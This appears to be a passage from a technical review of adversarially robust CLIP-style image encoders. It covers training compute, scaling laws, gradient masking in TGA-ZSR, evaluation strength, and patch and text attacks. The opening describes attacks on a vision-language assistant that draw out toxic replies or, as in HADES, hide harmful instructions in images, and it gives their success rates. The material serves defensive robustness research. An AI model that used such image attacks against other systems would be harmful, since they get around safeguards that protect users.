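With AdvXL's ViT-g/14, the assistant gives half as many toxic replies as with FARE-4 at an attack radius of 16/255, and almost two thirds fewer at 128/255, where FARE-4 does worse than ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues' 2026 study also reports less toxic text from its robust models at every attack strength. But the counts are rough. An attacker with a larger radius can reuse any image from a smaller one, so the worst-case count can't fall as the radius grows, yet OpenAI's count falls from 573 to 503. Some of the larger attacks must have missed more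 effective images. The table also has no results for unaltered images, so it's unclear how many toxic replies the prompts would have produced by themselves.

The second test, HADES, moves the harmful part of a request out of the text and into the image, partly as written words. Over 600 harmful instructions, it succeeded 62.4% of the time against OpenAI's encoder, 55.9% against FARE-4, 48.1% against ViT-g/14 and 45.4% against ViT-H/14. Adversarial training didn't prepare the encoders for this kind of attack, which doesn't use small changes to pixels.

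Poor reading may account for some of AdvXL's advantage here, because an assistant that can't read the words in an image won't act on them. The AdvXL assistants answer only about 25% of TextVQA's questions correctly, against 44% with OpenAI's encoder. But poor reading can't account for the whole advantage, because Sim-CLIP-4, another fine-tuned CLIP encoder, reads equally badly and HADES still succeeds against it 55.8% of the time. ΔLLaVA reads text almost as well as ordinary LLaVA, so running HADES on it would help separate the effect of poor reading from that of robustness.

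## What adversarial pretraining costs in compute

Training ΔCLIP's image encoder took roughly 5.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is about 570 times as many as fine-tuning FARE-4 took, but probably slightly fewer than OpenAI needed to train the image encoder that FARE-4 starts from. The attacks multiplied ΔCLIP's training compute by only about 2.7 because the training used few attack steps.

These totals are estimates calculated from published training schedules, not figures the developers reported. They cover only the image encoder and could easily be off by tens of percent.

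### What an attack step costs

Most of a network's compute goes to multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. In the forward pass, a layer with weights W turns an input a into Wa. The backward pass computes two more products of about the same size. One gives how the loss changes with a, which is used to continue the backward pass through the previous layer, and the other gives how the loss changes with W, which is used to update the weights. An ordinary training update therefore takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass.

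An attack changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone, so it can skip the last of these products. Each PGD step then costs about two forward passes, and a full update with PGD-K costs 2K + 3. Compared with ordinary training, the cost grows by a factor of

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}.$$

| Attack steps K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to ordinary training | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

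This method of counting compute comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their training uses PGD-10 and takes 9 times as much compute as ordinary training, rather than 7.7, because its loss (TRADES) also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The attack takes as much compute as 21 forward passes, including one on the clean image, and the update on both images takes as much as another 6.

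*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) counts every backward pass as two forward passes, even during the attack. By that count, each PGD step takes as much compute as an ordinary training update, so PGD-10 multiplies training compute by 11. This estimate is too high if the software skips the weight gradients, which the attack doesn't need.

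The 5- to 10-fold increase in compute that Wang and colleagues mention in *Double Visual Defense* corresponds to 6 to 13 attack steps under the formula. That range fits conventional adversarial training with PGD-10, but ΔCLIP was trained with only two to four steps.

### Reconstructing AdvXL's compute figure

Wang, Li and colleagues give the training compute of AdvXL's ViT-g/14 as 63.4, in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, or 10¹⁹ operations. They don't explain how they counted, but a simple formula comes very close. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a token, and adds one extra token for the image as a whole. In a forward pass, each token takes part in about one multiplication per parameter. For each training stage, the formula is

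$$\text{compute}=\text{samples}\times\text{tokens}\times\text{parameters}\times(K+1).$$

An 84-pixel image has 36 patches and so 37 tokens. The ViT-g/14 has 1.013 billion parameters and saw 5.12 billion of these images with PGD-2, which gives

$$5.12\times10^{9}\times37\times1.013\times10^{9}\times3\approx57.6\times10^{19}.$$

The two stages on larger images add 4.0 and 1.5 units, for a total of 63.1. The same formula works for AdvXL's other models:

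| Model | Pretraining data | Reported | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| ViT-H/14, final model | DataComp-1B | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| ViT-g/14, final model | DataComp-1B | 63.4 | 63.1 |

The close match suggests that the published figures include only forward passes, one for each attack step and one for the update. A multiplication and the addition that follows it also seem to count as one operation, rather than the two used in most estimates of training compute. With both operations and the backward passes included, PGD-2 takes 14 operations per parameter and token instead of 3, and PGD-3 takes 18 instead of 4. The ViT-g/14 then comes to about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, nearly five times the published number.

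The reconstruction also suggests that the AdvXL paper probably misstates the size of its final ViT-H/14. The paper lists 304 million parameters, which is the size of a ViT-L. A model that small would have needed only 18.9 units of compute, less than half the reported 39.6. The usual size of a ViT-H/14, about 632 million parameters, gives 39.3.

### Twelve times the previous best, or 250

Wang, Li and colleagues say that their largest model used about 12 times as much compute as the previous best, Swin-L, which they list at 5.3 units. Leaving out the backward passes hardly changes this ratio, because it lowers both totals by nearly the same factor.

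They also estimate that training on 5.12 billion full-size images with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute as AdvXL, or 250 times as much as Swin-L. The first figure is about right if every image is 336 pixels wide and every attack has three steps, since the formula then gives 19. But Swin-L was trained on 224-pixel images. At that size, training without AdvXL's savings would take only about 8 times as much compute as AdvXL, or 100 times as much as Swin-L.

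Most of the compute savings come from using small images. An 84-pixel image has about a sixteenth as many tokens as a 336-pixel one, while going from PGD-3 to PGD-2 saves only about a fifth of the compute. In AdvXL's experiments, training on small images reduced accuracy somewhat.

### ΔCLIP, stage by stage

The same calculation works for ΔCLIP's three stages, assuming 632 million parameters. The third column uses AdvXL's units. The last two columns are in units of 10²¹ operations, include backward passes, and count additions separately from multiplications.

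| Stage | Tokens and attack | AdvXL's units | With attacks | Without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65, PGD-2 | 63.1 | 2.94 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 257, PGD-3 | 33.3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 577, PGD-4 | 23.3 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| Total | | 119.7 | 5.47 | 2.04 |

Adversarial training therefore multiplied the compute for this schedule by about 2.7. The last stage uses 2% of the samples but 19% of the compute, because its images are large and its attack has the most steps.

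A developer who didn't need robustness would probably choose a different schedule. CLIPA-v2's non-robust ViT-H/14 used smaller images in its first stage and took about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations by the same count, less than half of ΔCLIP's total.

These estimates leave out several things:

- The frozen text encoder has to process each caption.
- The clean training run that produced the text encoder would add about 2.0 × 10²¹ operations if it also included an image encoder of ΔCLIP's size.
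- The captioning decoder runs in every update, and also in every attack step if PGD targets the captioning loss.
- Attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, adds about 1% for 112-pixel images and 8% for 336-pixel ones.
- Data loading, early experiments and writing the synthetic captions all took computing time too.

### A week on a TPU v4-512

Wang and colleagues report that training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512, a section of one of Google's AI supercomputers. The 512 is most likely the number of TensorCores, the units that multiply matrices, because Google normally names TPU v4 systems by their TensorCore count. Each chip has two TensorCores (Jouppi and Swing, 2023, *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*), so a v4-512 should have 256 chips.

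Google Cloud lists a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second for each chip, so 256 chips could perform at most 4.3 × 10²² operations in a week. The estimate for ΔCLIP is 13% of that maximum, or 6% if the name means 512 chips.

Large training runs often reach a third or more of peak speed, so 13% is low. The estimate omits the text encoder, the decoder and some other computation, which probably explains part of the gap, and small images can leave chips idle while data loads. The reported week fits the estimate, but it would also fit one twice as large.

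A week on 256 chips is about 43,000 chip-hours, so the run costs about $43,000 for every dollar of a chip's hourly rental price. Wang and colleagues thank Google's TPU Research Cloud and two cloud-credit programmes for part of their computing, so they didn't pay for all of it themselves. Still, a run this long is hard to repeat just to test one setting, which may be why they publish so few experiments on ΔCLIP's training.

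Making the assistant robust took much less compute. Δ²LLaVA-8 trained for about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics cards, or about 1,150 card-hours. An A5000 is slower than a TPU v4, so the difference in compute is larger than the difference in hours.

### Compared with fine-tuning

FARE-4's fine-tuning used 2.56 million samples and a ViT-L/14, which has 304 million parameters. PGD-10 and the weight update take 23 forward passes per image, and the original CLIP encoder needs one more to compute the target vector. With 257 tokens per image, the total is

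$$2.56\times10^{6}\times257\times304\times10^{6}\times2\times24\approx9.6\times10^{18}.$$

ΔCLIP took about 570 times as much compute as FARE-4. It trained on 2,250 times as many samples, but each sample needed a quarter as much compute on average because the images were small and the attacks weaker. At the ΔCLIP run's efficiency, a single TPU v4 chip could fine-tune FARE-4 in about three days.

The table gives the same count for the other training runs. Each figure excludes the compute used to produce the pretrained weights the run started from.

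| Training run | Attacked images | Operations (10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | no | 6,000 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | yes | 5,500 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | yes | 2,900 |
| CLIPA-v2, ViT-H/14 | no | 2,600 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | yes | 1,800 |
| Swin-L | yes | 240 |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | yes | 10 |
| AdvFLYP, ViT-B/32 | yes | at least 0.6 |

FARE-4's run took about 0.16% as much compute as OpenAI's, in line with the estimate of about 0.2% in *Robust CLIP*. But FARE-4 requires an already trained CLIP, and the two runs together take slightly more compute than ΔCLIP. OpenAI's schedule also used a lot of compute by later standards, because all of its training images were full size.

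Swin-L is about as robust as ΔCLIP on ImageNet with about 1/23 of the compute, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels and only had to learn 1,000 categories. Most of ΔCLIP's extra compute improved robustness on images and categories outside ImageNet.

Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a CLIP-style model adversarially with 10 or 100 times FARE-4's compute. A run of that size would still use much less compute than ΔCLIP did, and its results would show how much of ΔCLIP's advantage requires all of that compute.

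### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model improves with size, data or compute. The published laws for adversarial training come from runs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos, and their predictions are not encouraging.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks and fitted a power law relating compute to the best accuracy under AutoAttack. The exponent was 0.01, so using ten times the compute raises accuracy by about 2.3%, for example from 60% to about 61.4%.

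Bartoldson and colleagues also took the data into account. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in CIFAR-10's style, and fitted the loss to

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. The last term, E, is a floor that no amount of either can remove. In their fits, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

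Their scaling law helped them train a classifier that set a new record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Training took more than 10²¹ operations, at least a fifth of ΔCLIP's compute, even though the images were only 32 pixels wide. The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly 200 million times what ΔCLIP used.

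Some of that ceiling comes from the attack itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit, though three people from the same team are a small sample.

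This limit may matter less for ΔCLIP and AdvXL. Their tests mostly use a radius half as large (4/255) on much bigger images, where an attack probably makes an object unrecognizable less often.

AdvXL's results also improve much faster with compute than under the CIFAR-10 scaling laws. From its smallest ViT-B/16 to the ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, compute rises about 80-fold and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rises from 52.5% to 68.2%. The implied exponent is about 0.06, six times the one Debenedetti and colleagues found. AdvXL added many more real images as compute increased, while Debenedetti and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 and up to a million synthetic images.

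If the ViT-g/14's robust accuracy of 71.0% rose at AdvXL's rate, ten times the compute would bring it to about 81%. At the CIFAR-10 rate, it would reach only about 73%. The higher figure looks optimistic because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which was 83.9% for both of AdvXL's largest models. Unless clean accuracy also rose, the model would have to classify nearly every photo it gets right without an attack correctly under attack too.

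Robustness also depends on how compute is divided between model size and training length. Bartoldson and colleagues find that, with high-quality data, model size and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 has 1.6 times as many parameters as its ViT-H/14 but was trained on the same number of samples, and it was only 1.2 points more robust. If the rule carries over to web images, splitting the extra compute between a somewhat larger model and longer training would have worked better.

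The same law predicts that a model half the optimal size, trained for longer, can match the optimal model's loss with only about 10% more training compute. The smaller model would take much less compute to run, which could matter more to ΔCLIP's users than another point of accuracy, since ΔCLIP's encoder takes about twice as much computation per image as OpenAI's.

There seems to be no published scaling law for adversarial training of CLIP-style models, and fitting one would take many runs at different sizes. Even if each run used only 1% of ΔCLIP's compute, 50 runs would use half as much compute as ΔCLIP did.

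## Whether the robustness claims hold under strong attacks

AdvXL's 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet comes from the full AutoAttack, while ΔCLIP's figures come from only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Both sets of figures are probably close to right, but testing with weak attacks can greatly overstate robustness, as happened with the fine-tuned model TGA-ZSR.

### A defence that failed under AutoAttack

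In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) mapped which parts of a photo CLIP matches with a category's text by comparing the vector for each part with the text's vector. On a clean photo of a dog, the map may centre on the dog's head, and an attack can shift it to the background. Their method, TGA-ZSR, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images while keeping these maps close to the original model's.

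Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR themselves for *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, using the released code. The table gives average accuracy in percent on their 14 datasets. The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack uses the model's gradients, as PGD does, but optimizes a different loss.

| Model | PGD-10, 1/255 | CW, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD-10, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
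| FARE | 21.9 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| TeCoA | 33.8 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 35.9 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 39.2 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.9 | 38.2 | 0.07 | 9.3 | 0.02 |

At 1/255, TGA-ZSR comes second under both PGD and CW. Under AutoAttack, it does no better than undefended CLIP, which scores 0.05%. Testing with both PGD and CW didn't reveal this problem because the two attacks rely on gradients in much the same way.

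PGD follows the gradient, so it finds an adversarial image only if the gradient points towards one. Suppose the correct category's lead over the others depends on a single colour value, and raising that value by 3 makes the model misclassify the image. If the lead shrinks steadily as the value rises, the gradient points towards the mistake and PGD finds it. If the lead first grows a little and then collapses, the gradient at the original image points the other way, so PGD lowers the value and fails, although the mistake is just as close. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is less likely to defeat AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that doesn't use gradients.

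Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking, since a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by misleading the training attack. TGA-ZSR trains against PGD-2, a weak attack, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other fine-tuned models in the table also trained against PGD-2 and AutoAttack lowers their scores at 1/255 by only 1 to 2 points.

Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the attack strength of 1/255. That might explain its steep fall under PGD at 2/255, but not its collapse under AutoAttack at 1/255, the radius used in training.

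### The original TGA-ZSR results

Yu and colleagues report much better results for TGA-ZSR, with average accuracy on 16 datasets of 42.1% under PGD-100 and 30.9% under AutoAttack. But even in their tests, its lead over PMG-AFT, which scores 32.5% and 30.8%, shrinks from 9.6 points under PGD-100 to 0.1 under AutoAttack. They acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack "remains limited".

The two TGA-ZSR figures also come from different training settings. The method's loss is

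$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{AR}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{AMC}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on attacked images. The second keeps the new model's maps for attacked images close to the original CLIP's maps for clean ones, and the third compares the two models' maps on clean images. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for the PGD test but to 0.009 for AutoAttack, and they give no AutoAttack result for β = 0.05.

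Their PGD-100 results for other values of β suggest that this matters a great deal:

| β | Average accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 |
| 0.03 | 31.6 |
| 0.04 | 37.3 |
| 0.05 | 42.0 |
| 0.06 | 40.2 |

With β at 0.009, accuracy would probably be about 31.7% under PGD-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 30.9%, less than a point lower, so this version looks about as robust as its PGD accuracy implies. The extra ten points appear only at higher values of β and come from a term that doesn't involve attacked images, so they are hard to explain as real robustness. Masked gradients would explain them, and would also explain the near-zero score in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* if Xing and colleagues used the released setting of 0.05.

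The choice of β may have made the problem worse. Yu and colleagues chose the value with the best clean and robust accuracy on held-out images. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.05 increased robust accuracy on those images from 47.3% to 64.0%, which is surprisingly large for such a small change. If they measured robust accuracy with PGD, their search would have favoured the values for which PGD most overestimated robustness.

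### Grading the tests of AdvXL and ΔCLIP

AdvXL has the better test of the two, with all four attacks and more images.

The number of images determines the sampling error. If a model's measured accuracy is p on n random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For ΔCLIP's 60.0% on ImageNet this is 1.5 points, and about twice the standard error gives a 95% margin of 3.0.

| Result | Attacks | Images | Robust accuracy |
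|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL ViT-g/14, ImageNet | full AutoAttack | 5,000 | 71.0 ± 1.3 |
| ΔCLIP, ImageNet | two versions of APGD | 1,000 | 60.0 ± 3.0 |
| ΔCLIP, Stanford Cars | two versions of APGD | 1,000 | 88.0 ± 2.0 |
| ΔCLIP, mean of 15 datasets | two versions of APGD | 15,000 | 54.6 ± 0.7 |

These margins account only for chance in the selection of images. Testing more images would shrink them but wouldn't correct for an attack that misses mistakes. TGA-ZSR's 37.9% under PGD has a small sampling error but is almost 38 points too high.

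The shorter test has the advantage that ΔCLIP and the fine-tuned models faced the same attacks. *Robust CLIP* used it for FARE and TeCoA, and *Robustness in Both Domains* also uses the first two attacks in AutoAttack to test image encoders. The comparison is fair as long as none of the models masks its gradients. If one does, the ranking can reverse, as it did for TGA-ZSR and PMG-AFT.

### What the missing attacks could change

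Wang and colleagues didn't test ΔCLIP against FAB or Square Attack. They probably did test it against the targeted version of APGD, since they say they followed *Robust CLIP*, which used that version, but they mention only "APGD-100 with DLR loss".

If the ΔCLIP evaluation used untargeted APGD, the targeted version is the attack most likely to lower the model's scores. It often finds mistakes that an untargeted attack misses, even in models with useful gradients. Once both versions of APGD have run, FAB and Square usually add little for such models, and Square is mainly useful for detecting gradient masking.

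As a rough guide, Xing and colleagues found that replacing PGD-10 with the full AutoAttack at 1/255 lowered the scores of every model except TGA-ZSR by 0.9 to 2.0 points. ΔCLIP has already been tested with stronger attacks than PGD-10, so the full AutoAttack would probably lower its scores by no more than 2 points. Even a 2-point loss on every dataset would leave its mean more than 27 points above TeCoA-4's.

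This estimate assumes that ΔCLIP doesn't mask its gradients, and Wang and colleagues did few of the usual checks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described several warning signs of masking, such as gradient-free attacks doing better than gradient-based ones, or accuracy staying high even when the attacker can change the image without limit. Wang and colleagues tested the zero-shot classifier at only one radius, 4/255. They report no gradient-free attacks and no attacks using images designed to fool a different model.

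Other results make it unlikely that ΔCLIP masks its gradients as much as TGA-ZSR does. On EuroSAT, APGD pushed ΔCLIP's accuracy below chance, so the gradients clearly led to mistakes there. In the assistant tests, ΔLLaVA's caption scores kept falling as the attack radius grew, and at 16/255 more than half of the targeted attacks succeeded. AdvXL's ViT-H/14, which has the same architecture as ΔCLIP and similar web pretraining, did well under the full AutoAttack after its ImageNet stages.

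The attacked images can also provide a clue to robustness, because fooling a truly robust encoder may require adding features of the target category that other models can recognise. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, altered photos to raise their similarity to a chosen category, using CLIP, SigLIP and four adversarially fine-tuned encoders. They then used a separate ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labels, to measure how strongly the altered photos resembled that category.

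At 4/255, the ResNet detected almost no sign of the target, whichever encoder the attack used. At 16/255 and 64/255, photos made with the robust encoders showed much more of the target than those made with CLIP. TeCoA at 64/255 gave the strongest result, 5.24 on Yang and Zhou's scale. In their reference test, a half-and-half blend with a real photo of the target averaged 5.37.

In the main comparison, each encoder measured how similar the photos attacked against it were to the target. CLIP's similarities were higher than TeCoA's or FARE's, yet the ResNet detected the target least in the photos attacked against CLIP. An attack can therefore score very highly on the encoder it was designed for while adding little that another model recognises.

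Yang and Zhou's six encoders don't include AdvXL or ΔCLIP, but the same test would work on both. The attacks on Δ²LLaVA that produced readable fragments of the target sentence already provide similar evidence, because gradients that lead an attack to draw words probably carry real information about the image.

### Is 88% on Stanford Cars believable?

ΔCLIP's most surprising result is on Stanford Cars, where its accuracy is 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 images, so the real drop could be between about 2 and 6 points. The next table gives robust accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy on several datasets.

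| Dataset | ΔCLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 96 | 22 | 20 |
| Caltech101 | 94 | 78 | 76 |
| Flowers | 87 | 32 | 21 |
| Pets | 85 | 73 | 58 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 75 | 17 | 11 |

Under attack, ΔCLIP keeps more of its clean accuracy on Stanford Cars than on any of the other 14 datasets. The fine-tuned models lose almost four fifths of their clean accuracy on Stanford Cars, although they do fairly well on Caltech101. This contrast could come from masked gradients or an error in the test, so the result is worth rechecking.

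It is also plausible that, without masking, ΔCLIP learned to separate the right car model from the wrong ones by a wide margin. The web has many car photos whose captions name the model, and ΔCLIP trained against attacks on such pairs. AdvFLYP's results under the full AutoAttack fit this explanation. On Stanford Cars at 1/255, AdvFLYP with both penalties keeps 51% of its clean accuracy, while TeCoA keeps 35%. Masking also seems unlikely to affect one dataset so strongly when the same image encoder fails on EuroSAT.

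A second test would be to run FAB and Square on the 880 photos that survived APGD. In AutoAttack's standard version, FAB takes up to 900 gradient steps per image, and Square tries up to 5,000 altered images. By the compute count used earlier, running both would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half of FARE-4's fine-tuning and under a thousandth of ΔCLIP's training. Testing at radii of 8/255 and above would also help. Accuracy should fall steadily towards zero as the radius grows, and a figure that stayed near 88% would strongly suggest masking.

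### Tests by other groups

Malik, Naseer and Khan, who had no part in developing ΔCLIP, confirmed with a PGD-100 test that a smaller version of it is far more robust than FARE-4. But PGD-100 also relies on gradients, so if APGD overestimates a model's robustness, PGD-100 could too.

Malik's team also found AdvXL's encoders robust in other uses, but they didn't retest the 71.0% figure on ImageNet. A direct check would be to rerun the full AutoAttack on the original classifier, using the public weights.

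An independent AutoAttack result would be more useful for ΔCLIP, since its developers left out half of the attacks. The smaller model would be convenient to test first because its outside evaluation already covers Stanford Cars and each attack step takes much less compute.

### Patches and universal perturbations

Even the strongest test at 4/255 covers only one kind of attack. AdvXL also held up well under an ℓ2 attack and less well under an ℓ1 attack, but both tests allowed much smaller changes than a visible patch, which can completely replace the colours in a small part of the image.

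A patch of 50 × 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values. If each changes by a third of the full range, the change has an ℓ1 size of 2,500 and an ℓ2 size of about 29. AdvXL's tests limited these sizes to 75 and 2. Training against changes of 4/255 makes an encoder less sensitive to faint patterns spread over the image, but does little to make it less sensitive to a bright object in one corner.

*X-Transfer* (2025) tested fine-tuned encoders against universal perturbations, in which an attacker applies one fixed pattern to many images. These are usually weaker than attacks designed for each image, but the attacker can prepare them in advance. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

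| Kind of universal perturbation | FARE-2 | TeCoA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| ℓ2 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Patch | about 96 | about 96 |

Both encoders were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and their robustness transfers well to universal ℓ∞ perturbations. It transfers less well to ℓ2 perturbations, especially for FARE-2, and hardly at all to patches.

*X-Transfer* didn't test encoders trained adversarially from scratch. AdvXL's ℓ2 result suggests that such encoders might do better against faint universal patterns, though the two tests used different attacks and their figures aren't directly comparable. ΔCLIP's much longer training might also help. There is less reason to expect an improvement against patches, because AdvXL and ΔCLIP trained against the same general type of attack as FARE-2 and TeCoA-2. Training on images with adversarial patches would address vulnerability to patches more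 directly.

### Attacks on the text encoder

AdvXL and ΔCLIP both leave the text encoder undefended, but this doesn't weaken their results for image classification. AdvXL's finished ImageNet models no longer use a text encoder, and the operator of a ΔCLIP classifier, not the attacker, writes the category texts.

It matters more in an image search engine, where users type the queries, or in an image generator that uses CLIP to process its instructions. A misspelling can then move the text's vector, however robust the image encoder is. *Robustness in Both Domains* introduced a defence called LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to text. For a sentence S, it trains a new text encoder ψ on

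$$\max_{d(S,S')\le k}\big\|\psi(S')-\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}(S)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ is the original text encoder. The distance d counts how many characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn S into S′. LEAF trains with k = 1, so the encoder learns to give a sentence with one altered character nearly the same vector as the original.

On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, LEAF raised CLIP's accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character was altered. About half of that improvement came from training on random alterations, and the rest from searching for more harmful ones. In image-text retrieval with two altered characters, LEAF's recall was on average 10 points higher than that of ordinary CLIP models.

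Changing a single character can also alter what a sentence means, as when "cat" becomes "car". An encoder trained to ignore that change would lose a distinction it needs. When the team allowed such alterations in training, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, even though the image encoder stayed the same. Excluding alterations that produce new English words avoided most of the loss.

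The results confirm that robustness in one encoder doesn't transfer to the other. Only models with robust image and text encoders resisted attacks on both images and text.

LEAF could probably make ΔCLIP's text encoder more robust too, since it trains that encoder separately and needs no attacked images. LEAF's training used 80,000 texts for 30 epochs, much less than ΔCLIP's pretraining. But even small shifts in the category texts' vectors can change how the model classifies images, so ΔCLIP would need new tests of clean and robust accuracy afterwards.
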